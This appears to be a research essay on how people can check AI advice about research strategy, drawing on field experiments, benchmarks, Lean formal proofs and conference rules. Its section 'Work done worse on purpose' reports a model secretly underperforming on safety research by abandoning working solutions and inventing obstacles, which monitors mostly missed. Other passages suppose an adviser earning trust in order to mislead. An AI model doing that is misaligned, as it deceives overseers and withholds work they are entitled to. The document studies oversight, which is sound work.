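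A proposal that nobody pursued might still be a missed opportunity, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare AI proposals with real papers without knowing which was which. The experts gave the lowest marks to proposals that resembled no human paper, and judged the AI proposals weakest on expected success. Zhong and colleagues infer that those directions were weaker. That may be right, but the experts were again rating ideas that nobody had tried. If researchers in a field share a blind spot, it will affect both what they publish and how they review proposals.

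In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set. A separate AI system then ran the experiments, including those ranked last. Three model judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice was the judges' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written down first did nearly as well. The models also tended to favour experiments that were likely to give the result they had predicted. So the models were good at producing worthwhile experiments, but the evidence that they could tell which were best was weak. Both conclusions depend on other models' opinions, since no human judged the results.

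Kanke also cites *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark from August 2026 on judging AI safety research proposals. According to Kanke, it found that automated judges matched experts' preferences little better than chance. Experts often disagree with one another, so a low score could mean that the models judge poorly or that there is no settled expert view to match.

### Whether a major insight is recognisable once stated

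A more hopeful argument from the history of science is that someone who has made an important breakthrough can usually explain the main insight well enough to convince listeners that it would be major if true, even if they aren't convinced that it is true. Examples include Einstein's proposal that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, and the main insights of Darwin, Gödel and Shannon. If this is right, an overseer might recognise a great research direction from a short explanation, even if the direction came from an intuition nobody could reproduce.

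The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists signs that a supposed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. One is that the paper has no clear overview of how it gets past the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts, which a reader can notice without checking the proof. An overseer could similarly ask an AI adviser to name the step where a proposal does something that earlier proposals couldn't.

Darwin's case gives the argument mixed support. When the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley understood natural selection, he thought how stupid he had been not to think of it himself. But members of the Linnean Society in London heard papers on the idea by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace in July 1858, and the society's president remarked the following year that 1858 had brought no striking, revolutionary discovery. Biologists also largely overlooked the importance of Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in peas from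 its publication in 1866 until 1900.

Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift is a different kind of case, because most geologists recognised the idea's importance but misjudged whether it was true. He proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and anyone could see that this would transform geology if it were true. Most geologists rejected the theory for decades, partly because he had no convincing account of what moved the continents. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that people will see how much an idea would matter. But someone deciding whether to fund Wegener would also have needed to know whether he was likely to be right.

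Hindsight makes experts' sense of which ideas are compelling look more reliable than it is. We remember compelling ideas that succeeded and forget most of those that failed, such as William Thomson's 1867 theory that atoms are knotted vortices in an invisible fluid. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 proposals contain a major insight, and that experts find 9 of those compelling along with 5% of the rest. Experts would then find about 59 proposals compelling, of which only 9, or 15%, contain a major insight. But a historian who looked only at the 10 major insights would report that experts recognised nine out of ten.

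The argument's proponent concedes exceptions. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machines, a reasonable reader might have wondered whether they were important or just complicated. Physicists at first saw the quantum as a trick to make the equations work. A critic added that ideas often become compelling only after researchers have reorganised their field around them, and that researchers who insisted on compelling insights from the start would prevent many of the useful mistakes that lead to them. Another pointed out that engineers reached space by improving many components, not through a single great insight. Much AI research works this way, and a test for great insights won't help a laboratory choose between two sensible engineering projects.

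The proponent also applied the test to proposals for making AI safe, including decomposed oversight. He had become less convinced that splitting up a task allows better supervision, because people already split things up whenever they evaluate them, and the hard part is saying how to do it. Other capable researchers still found these proposals promising. The only way he knew to change their minds was to get them to analyse each proposal until they saw the problem themselves, which he admitted would take a long time.

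## Field studies of people acting on strategic advice

A small-business owner whose adviser says to cut prices or open a second shop faces much the same problem as a research director. Whether the advice is good depends on the particular business. The results take months or years to arrive, and the owner never learns how the rejected option would have turned out. But there are many small businesses, and they all keep track of their money, so researchers can give an adviser to some owners and not to others and compare their profits.

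### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice with 640 business owners in Kenya, including owners of fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Otis and colleagues randomly chose 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that was set up to answer each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. Everyone reported revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and up to four in the two months afterwards.

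On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that started out above and below the median. According to the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is firmer. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, and researchers usually want 0.05 or less.

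No single stall owner could have discovered this loss, because one whose profits fell by a tenth could have blamed the weather or a new competitor. It became visible only because several hundred similar businesses went without the assistant over the same months.

### Did the weaker owners choose the wrong advice?

The average owner with the assistant received about two dozen suggestions. If the weaker owners received good suggestions but picked bad ones, the experiment would be direct evidence that people can fail to recognise good advice.

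Some of the data fit that explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from their questions, and it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. Both groups changed their businesses in response to the advice, so the difference probably came from how they used it. Weaker owners who had the assistant were more likely to report discounts or advertising than weaker owners who didn't. Stronger owners reported more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

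In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers concluded that the key factor was whether an owner had "the judgment to distinguish good AI advice from bad". Their data don't establish this. Their online appendix reports that, without the assistant, 41% of the weaker owners and 55% of the stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising. The assistant raised the weaker owners' share by about 12 percentage points, so they had only caught up with what the stronger owners were already doing. Perhaps discounts pay off only for a business with enough customers or cash, and the weaker owners misjudged whether the advice suited them. Or perhaps the advice was suitable and they carried it out badly.

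Two conversations in the appendix show how hard it is to distinguish skill at judging advice from the ability to carry it out. The assistant advised the owner of a fast-food stall, one of the stronger businesses, to offer unusual dishes. The owner objected that they would cost more to make and that higher prices might put off customers on low incomes. The assistant then suggested affordable local ingredients and smaller portions. The owner's objection looks like skilled checking. A milk seller with a weaker business asked what else to sell and followed the assistant's suggestion to try other dairy products, but later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. A better judge of advice might have foreseen this, but an owner with better contacts might have found a good supplier and profited from the same advice.

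Otis and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they didn't know whether the weaker owners' choices could improve or whether the harm came from deeper differences in skill. Researchers could test this by drawing suggestions at random and asking both weaker and stronger owners to carry them out. If the stronger owners still gained more, much of the gap would come from execution. Researchers could also test the owners' judgment without involving their own money or contacts by asking both groups which suggestions would suit somebody else's business.

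For now, the experiment is suggestive evidence about verification. It does show that access to an adviser can harm the people who most need advice, even after a warning. The researchers had told the owners that the assistant could be wrong and that they should think carefully about what to implement. The experiment also measured results for only two months, and advertising that loses money in October may bring in customers the following year.

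No replication seems to have appeared. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 startups, but the treated firms received information about how other firms use AI, not advice from an AI. Anderson (2026) registered a closer test, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, which was due to run until November 2026 and has no published results yet. Cirera (2026) plans a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*. These trials matter because GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model with access to a firm's accounts might filter out unsuitable suggestions itself.

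### People and models rating the same plans

Other researchers have compared how people and models rate business plans, without having anyone act on advice. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used 138 plans from a startup competition, each scored by three to five investors. GPT-3.5 scored the plans on the same form, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average. The model's and investors' scores were closest on a plan's finances and team, and furthest apart on how innovative it was.

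Individual investors agreed much less with one another, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the model agreed with the investors' average at 0.51. This comparison flatters the model, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores. If single judges agree at 0.25, the standard formula predicts that two separate panels of four would agree at

$$\frac{4\times 0.25}{1+3\times 0.25}\approx 0.57.$$

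The model agreed with a panel about as well as a second panel would have. That is impressive for a model from 2023, but the study had no data on which startups succeeded.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, also used expert opinion as the standard. They asked AI models which of two business models was more likely to succeed, then swapped the order and asked again. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the answer stayed the same in 30% to 81% of cases, depending on the AI model and the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When Doshi and colleagues combined many judgments from different AI models and prompts, the correlation with the experts rose to about 0.67. Combining judgments removed much of the inconsistency, but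 it doesn't show whether the experts were right.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared predictions with actual fundraising results. They took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025, and removed the names and the sums raised so far. Nineteen models compared every project with every other and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers divided up the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers recorded the predictions before the fundraising closed.

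| | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly outperformed the managers, but its lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Nobody could have known beforehand which of the nineteen models would be best. Still, several models did well, and an overseer who rejected their rankings in favour of a manager's opinion would have done worse.

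Outcomes were easy to check on Kickstarter because results arrived within weeks and every project ran whether or not an evaluator liked it, whereas a laboratory doesn't run the proposals it turns down. But the total a project raises measures how much it appeals to backers, not whether the product works or the company survives.

### How long a track record takes

Suppose a laboratory wants to judge an AI adviser on strategy purely by results. Each piece of advice eventually proves right or wrong, and a useless adviser would be right half the time. The laboratory will accept a 5% chance of trusting a useless adviser, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one who is right 60% of the time. If $p_0$ is the useless adviser's accuracy and $p_1$ the good one's, the number of independent decisions it needs is about

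$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.6$, the test requires 153 decisions, and the adviser passes by getting about 87 of them right. A laboratory that makes four major decisions a year would need about 38 years to complete it.

| Adviser's true accuracy | Decisions needed | Years at four a year |
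|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 |

Checking advice by its outcomes is therefore practical only when the adviser is nearly always right. A human adviser who is merely useful retires before building a record long enough to judge the advice by. An AI model has even less time, because developers replace it within months and its record does not apply to its successor.

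These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if someone can eventually say whether each decision was right and if the decisions are independent. If a year's four decisions all rest on the same view of where the field is going, they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between decisions in the same year, the laboratory would need about 380 decisions, or 96 years. The Kickstarter experiment had the same limitation, since its 870 comparisons all depended on the outcomes of 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues note that their sample can't reliably separate evaluators with similar scores.

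### Ways to get a record sooner

The laboratory could ask for many small forecasts. An adviser who recommends a new line of research presumably expects some things to happen along the way, such as a pilot result holding up on a larger model, a dataset being ready by March, or a rival group publishing first. Three forecasts a week would give more than 150 in a year. If the adviser states probabilities, each forecast carries more information than a yes or no. One common score squares the gap between the probability and what happened, so a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't.

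The forecasts still have to be about separate things and relevant to the advice. An adviser may predict delivery dates very well without knowing which project is worth doing.

Back-testing uses decisions whose results are already known. In *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), nine models tried to pick out startup founders who went on to succeed. The market's average success rate is only 1.9%. The leading investment firms do 2.9 times better, but about 94% of their picks still fail, so one failed pick is almost no evidence of an investor's ability. A back-test can cover many founders at once, without the very long wait for new results. The best model's picks succeeded at more than six times the market rate, and most of the models beat the human benchmarks.

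The danger is that a model may have read during training how a company turned out. Csaszar and colleagues used live projects to rule this out. Historical records also say little about plans that nobody tried, and a back-test is so cheap that people will run it on many advisers. If a laboratory tested nineteen useless advisers separately, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is

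$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%.$$

The winner should therefore face a second test on new cases before anyone relies on it.

An adviser can also say in advance what would show the advice to be wrong. For example, it might recommend a two-year programme but add that the laboratory should stop if error rates haven't fallen by a tenth after eight weeks. This reduces the harm from a mistake, though it doesn't do much to establish how good the adviser is.

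The value of such a condition depends on how much more often good programmes would meet it than bad ones. Suppose the laboratory thinks a programme has an even chance of being good. If good programmes reach the target 80% of the time and bad ones 40%, reaching it raises the chance that the programme is good to 67%, and missing it lowers that chance to 25%. If bad programmes reach the target 75% of the time, reaching it raises the chance only to 52%. An adviser who wants the programme to continue could propose a target that bad programmes reach almost as often as good ones, and the overseer would need to know the field fairly well to notice.

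### From questions people can check to questions they can't

All of these methods build a record on questions whose answers we can check. A defender of the reply can argue that this is enough, because if an adviser has been right about hundreds of things we could check, we should trust it on the rest. People often do this. A patient who has found a doctor reliable on small complaints will reasonably listen when the doctor recommends a major operation.

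The argument needs an assumption, which is that whatever made the adviser right before will also work on the new question. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time on checkable questions, and the overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that this skill carries over to strategy. If it doesn't, the adviser does no better than a coin. The overseer should then expect the strategic advice to be right

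$$0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.5=71\%$$

of the time. Another thousand checkable questions would make the overseer surer of the 80% but would do little to settle the 70%, which is the more doubtful of the two figures.

Some skill probably carries over from one task to another, because knowing a lot, reasoning carefully and noticing one's own uncertainty help with nearly everything. But Kahneman and Klein found that a professional can be skilled at some tasks and not at others, and the Kickstarter results suggest that the same is true of models. The two Claude models in the experiment were among the leading systems on most common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom at predicting which projects would raise money. A small Gemma model did better than one nearly seven times its size. Thirty projects are too few to be sure of any one model's rank, but an overseer who had chosen an adviser by its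 general reputation could have chosen badly.

Honesty may carry over even less reliably than skill. An adviser may be accurate only to earn trust, like one of the liars in the chess games. A model may also mislead without planning to, if developers reward it for being right on questions with known answers and for sounding convincing on the others. Its record on the first kind would be excellent but wouldn't show how it behaves on the second.

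An overseer can guard against this by not letting the adviser know which answers will be checked. Suppose the adviser answers 300 questions, and the overseer picks 30 at random and investigates them as thoroughly as necessary. If at least a tenth of all the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no error in the 30 would be at most about 4%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that most of the other 270 are right. This holds even if the adviser might have been tempted to cheat on some of them, because it couldn't tell which ones the overseer would investigate.

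A laboratory could treat some of its strategic decisions this way. When two projects look about equally promising, it could occasionally fund both or choose between them at random, and so learn how projects it would otherwise have rejected turn out. Funding some projects that its adviser had argued against would be expensive, but over several years the laboratory would have a fairer sample than one made up only of advice it had followed.

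Random checks work because every question has a chance of being picked. They can cover questions that are hard to check, but not questions that nobody can check, such as whether the laboratory should have spent the decade on a different problem. An adviser clever enough to be useful on such a question could probably also tell that nobody can check it.

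## What AI-produced research in 2026 shows about checking

In 2026, AI systems began to produce research faster than people could read it. Mathematicians, programmers and AI laboratories had to decide for themselves how to check it and what to accept. The evidence comes from real work, but it has no control groups because nobody set it up as an experiment. Checking was easiest in mathematics.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

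On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A careful referee can easily spend more than three hours on one paper, so checking these results by ordinary reading could take more work than producing them did.

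About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. A proof in Lean is a formal proof, which means that every step is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. Given two even numbers $a+a$ and $b+b$, the author of the proof has to supply a number that gives their sum when added to itself, and offers $a+b$. Lean then checks that

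$$(a+a)+(b+b)=(a+b)+(a+b),$$

which follows from the rules of addition. It makes no difference how the author thought of $a+b$, just as it made no difference how Ramanujan found house 204. A proof with millions of lines works the same way. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and people can also export the proof and check it with separate software, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out. Nobody has to trust the author or follow the overall idea.

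Someone still has to write the formal proof, and until recently this was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. Ramanujan's readers sometimes waited most of a century for a proof, but an AI system that finds a result can now often write the formal proof too.

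This is the best evidence for the reply to the objection from intuition, because a checker with no intuition about the subject can confirm a theorem regardless of how the AI reached it.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code the day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A wrong sign is easy to confirm, as Christiano would expect, but somebody first had to notice it. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the argument at that step.

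### What a Lean proof leaves to people

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The formal version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

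That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if the assumptions can't all be true at once, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem. Wentworth's proof about the best refrigerator had a similar weakness in its assumptions.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but not always. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the catalogue.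 Xena argues that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This reasoning makes sense for a catalogue, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group out and make the theorem false. A successful proof is less reassuring when an error could make the statement weaker.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory running the code, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had at least one bug that could have let a false proof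 through. Xena's author had no reason to think that OpenAI's proofs would fail the remaining tests, but for many of them nobody had yet done the tests systematically.

Even with these caveats, Lean saves a lot of work. Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is tedious, but much easier than reading the whole proof. The reader still has to know what the definitions should be, so Lean reduces the need for expertise but doesn't eliminate it.

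Lean also can't check whether a theorem is important. This was less of a difficulty for OpenAI's manuscripts because OpenAI gave the model its problems, and mathematicians already wanted many of them solved. If an AI proposes its own research programme, people have to judge the importance of questions that mathematicians may never have considered.

### Why a conference now asks for videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of proofs. Its committee introduced new rules for 2027 because of AI, explaining that people can now produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't say why the problem is interesting or where the research should go next.

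Each submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. According to the STOC instructions, the talk should cover the ideas and intuition behind the proofs, the main difficulties, and the importance of the results compared with earlier work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

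The committee also limited each author to five papers. It made all submissions public, partly so that reviewers could use AI without breaking confidentiality. Reviewers may use AI to support their judgment but not to replace it. Despite the limit, the public STOC list contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

The committee worried less about false proofs than about having too many submissions for a meaningful discussion, too many mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. Making proofs easier to check does little about any of these problems. Someone still has to decide which of 1,665 papers deserve attention, and checking correctness won't narrow the list much if nearly all of them are correct.

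A video is evidence about the author, and only indirectly about the paper. But an author who studies an AI's proof until they can explain it has learned some of the insight behind it. According to the reply to the objection, people wouldn't need to do this, and they don't need to in order to accept the theorem. STOC wants them to do it anyway, because a field needs people who know what to try next. The committee calls the rules experiments, and it is too early to say whether the videos will help anyone choose better papers.

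### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Programmers have long used automated tests to check software without reading all of it. Tests are weaker certificates than Lean proofs because a test covers only the cases its author thought of. They can also miss most of what makes code good to work with. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which maintainers (the people who look after a software project) would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. The AI systems that wrote them were from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also weren't very consistent, since they accepted only about 68% of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged.

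FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, tries to measure this wider judgment. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and turned their standards into explicit criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests, while others concern style, the quality of the AI's own tests, or whether it changed things it should have left alone. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer would treat as grounds for rejection. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

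Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the newer version, which has more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of a program, and a similar part has the same bug. An AI that fixes only the reported bug will pass a test for it, but a maintainer would want both fixed. The instructions are deliberately short so that the AI has to work out such things from the code, as a human contributor would.

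These criteria separated models that had scored similarly before. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0. The tasks were also larger, so the stricter criteria may not explain the whole difference. Scores are also rising quickly. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

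FrontierCode is encouraging for decomposed oversight because people turned much of a holistic judgment into parts that others can check. But the maintainers already had the judgment, and they had to do the work again for every task. Forty hours is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but it is a very long time to spend deciding whether to accept one change, especially if the maintainer could have written the change in an afternoon.

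The work also exposed mistakes in how maintainers usually judge code. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and closer review often found subtle cases that the original handled badly. During one automated audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code a project was already using, and people confirmed it and told the maintainers. An expert's approval is therefore a useful standard, but an overseer who relied only on maintainers' approval would have accepted that vulnerability.

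### Does auditing research take the same expertise as doing it?

In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) discuss a way of working in which a researcher supplies the question, intuition and critical judgment and remains responsible for quality control, while AI agents search the literature, run the experiments and write the drafts. They list "verification asymmetry" among its technical limitations. They argue that AI makes research easy to produce, but auditing it still takes as much expertise as doing it would have. This is nearly the opposite of Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

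The argument is too strong as a general rule, because Lean is a clear exception, and so is a large class of smaller checks. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models set one another mathematical questions and criticised the answers. A critic had to point to a specific fault, such as a counterexample or an algebraic mistake. When a panel of other models disagreed on whether the fault was real, people decided, without having to certify the whole answer. The ranking of the models stayed much the same when weaker models replaced the people, so in mathematics a judge can settle many disputes without being able to solve the problem.

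Marro and colleagues limit this to fields where a wrong answer has a fault that someone can confirm from a short excerpt. They mention subjective evaluation as an exception. Their method also lets a critic win by showing that an answer omits steps a judge would need. That rule is sensible for proofs, but an overseer who applied it to strategic advice would reject most of what a good adviser says.

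The argument about equal expertise is more convincing for the middle of a research project. An auditor might have to decide whether a comparison was fair, whether a surprising result is a bug, or whether the agents dropped an experiment too early. A checklist helps, but someone has to know what belongs on it for that project. FrontierCode suggests a compromise between the two positions, in which an expert writes the criteria and someone less expert can apply many of them. But research projects differ enough that an expert would often have to write new criteria.

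Feng and Liu also raise a longer-term problem. Researchers have traditionally developed their intuition partly through tedious work like reimplementing methods and tracking down bugs. If agents do all of this work, new researchers may get less of the practice that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs, and fewer people may be able to audit the agents. Feng and Liu also describe an earlier study of vibe researching in the social sciences, which concluded that agents did well on speed and coverage but struggled with original theory and tacit knowledge of a field.

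### METR's tasks without an automatic score

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

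METR also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

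Designing a good test of AI ability resembles choosing a research direction. The designer has to know what is already well understood, what would change people's minds, and what a model might exploit. A design can meet every stated requirement and still be pointless. METR could reject the AI's designs because its researchers build such tests for a living. An organisation without such researchers might have accepted some of them, and it would have had no automatic score to reveal the mistake.

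Models may still get better at such work. Kinniment and colleagues found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, and other models already predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks. But developers can more easily train models on tasks where a program can check the answers. If models keep improving faster on those tasks, they may do very well on everything an overseer can measure while giving much weaker advice about which direction to take.

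METR's researchers may have been able to reject the designs because they would have produced better ones themselves. When a model's designs become better than theirs, they will have to recognise merit in ideas they didn't think of, and their past success at rejecting bad designs won't show how well they can do that.

### Work done worse on purpose

In the cases so far, the models were presumably trying to do the task. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that were working and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors, which are meant to catch bad behaviour, mostly missed this. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that for many of the tasks an open refusal would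 arguably have been right.

OpenAI measured the problem with matched coding tasks. The model completed a smaller share of the graded items when the work was described as safety research than when described as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap, so its results did not predict how its successor would behave.

A reviewer who looked at only one piece of the weaker work would have had trouble telling it from an honest failure, because capable researchers also abandon promising approaches and run into obstacles. The difference became visible only over many tasks, as with the harm to the weaker businesses in Kenya.

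The reply to the objection doesn't cover this well, because it is about whether to accept an answer. An overseer can verify that everything a model delivered is correct and still not know that the model could have delivered more. Checking the list of trains couldn't rule out a better route either, which is harmless only if the friend who wrote it was trying to help.

OpenAI's comparison also needed tasks with graded items, and advice on research directions would have nothing to grade. A model that deliberately recommended a dull but respectable programme would look much like one that had no better idea. The overseer could ask the same question under two descriptions, and a change in the advice might reveal that the model was responding to the description. But someone would have to judge which recommendation was better.

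### Errors that nobody found

OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 manuscripts that had no Lean code, which is less than 1%. This is the share in which somebody found a serious error within a day, not the overall error rate. The other papers may be nearly all correct, or they may contain errors that take a specialist a month to notice, and we can't tell which from the withdrawals.

People can estimate how many errors remain by having two teams check the same work separately. If the first team finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

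$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first team finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it has probably found about half of all of them, which gives an estimated total of 20. The teams have found 16 different errors between them, so about 4 remain.

This works only if the teams search independently and every error is about equally easy to find. If both teams rely on the same AI model, they will tend to find the same errors. If they had found 9 errors in common instead of 6, they would have found 13 in total and the estimate would also be about 13, which would suggest that none are left. The estimate would be the same even if there were another 20 errors that neither team could find.

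An overseer can also plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures the reviewers' skill, but only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Such a test can miss covert underperformance, for example, because a reviewer looking for false statements may find none in work that is merely worse than it could have been.

Formal proofs are the main exception, because the kernel checks every step and a wrong one can pass only if the checker has a bug. For strategic advice, reviewers can't even start the estimate. Two teams of experienced researchers who reviewed the same research agenda would first have to agree on which of their objections were errors and which were differences of opinion, and they would have to decide that with the same kind of judgment they had used to write the objections.
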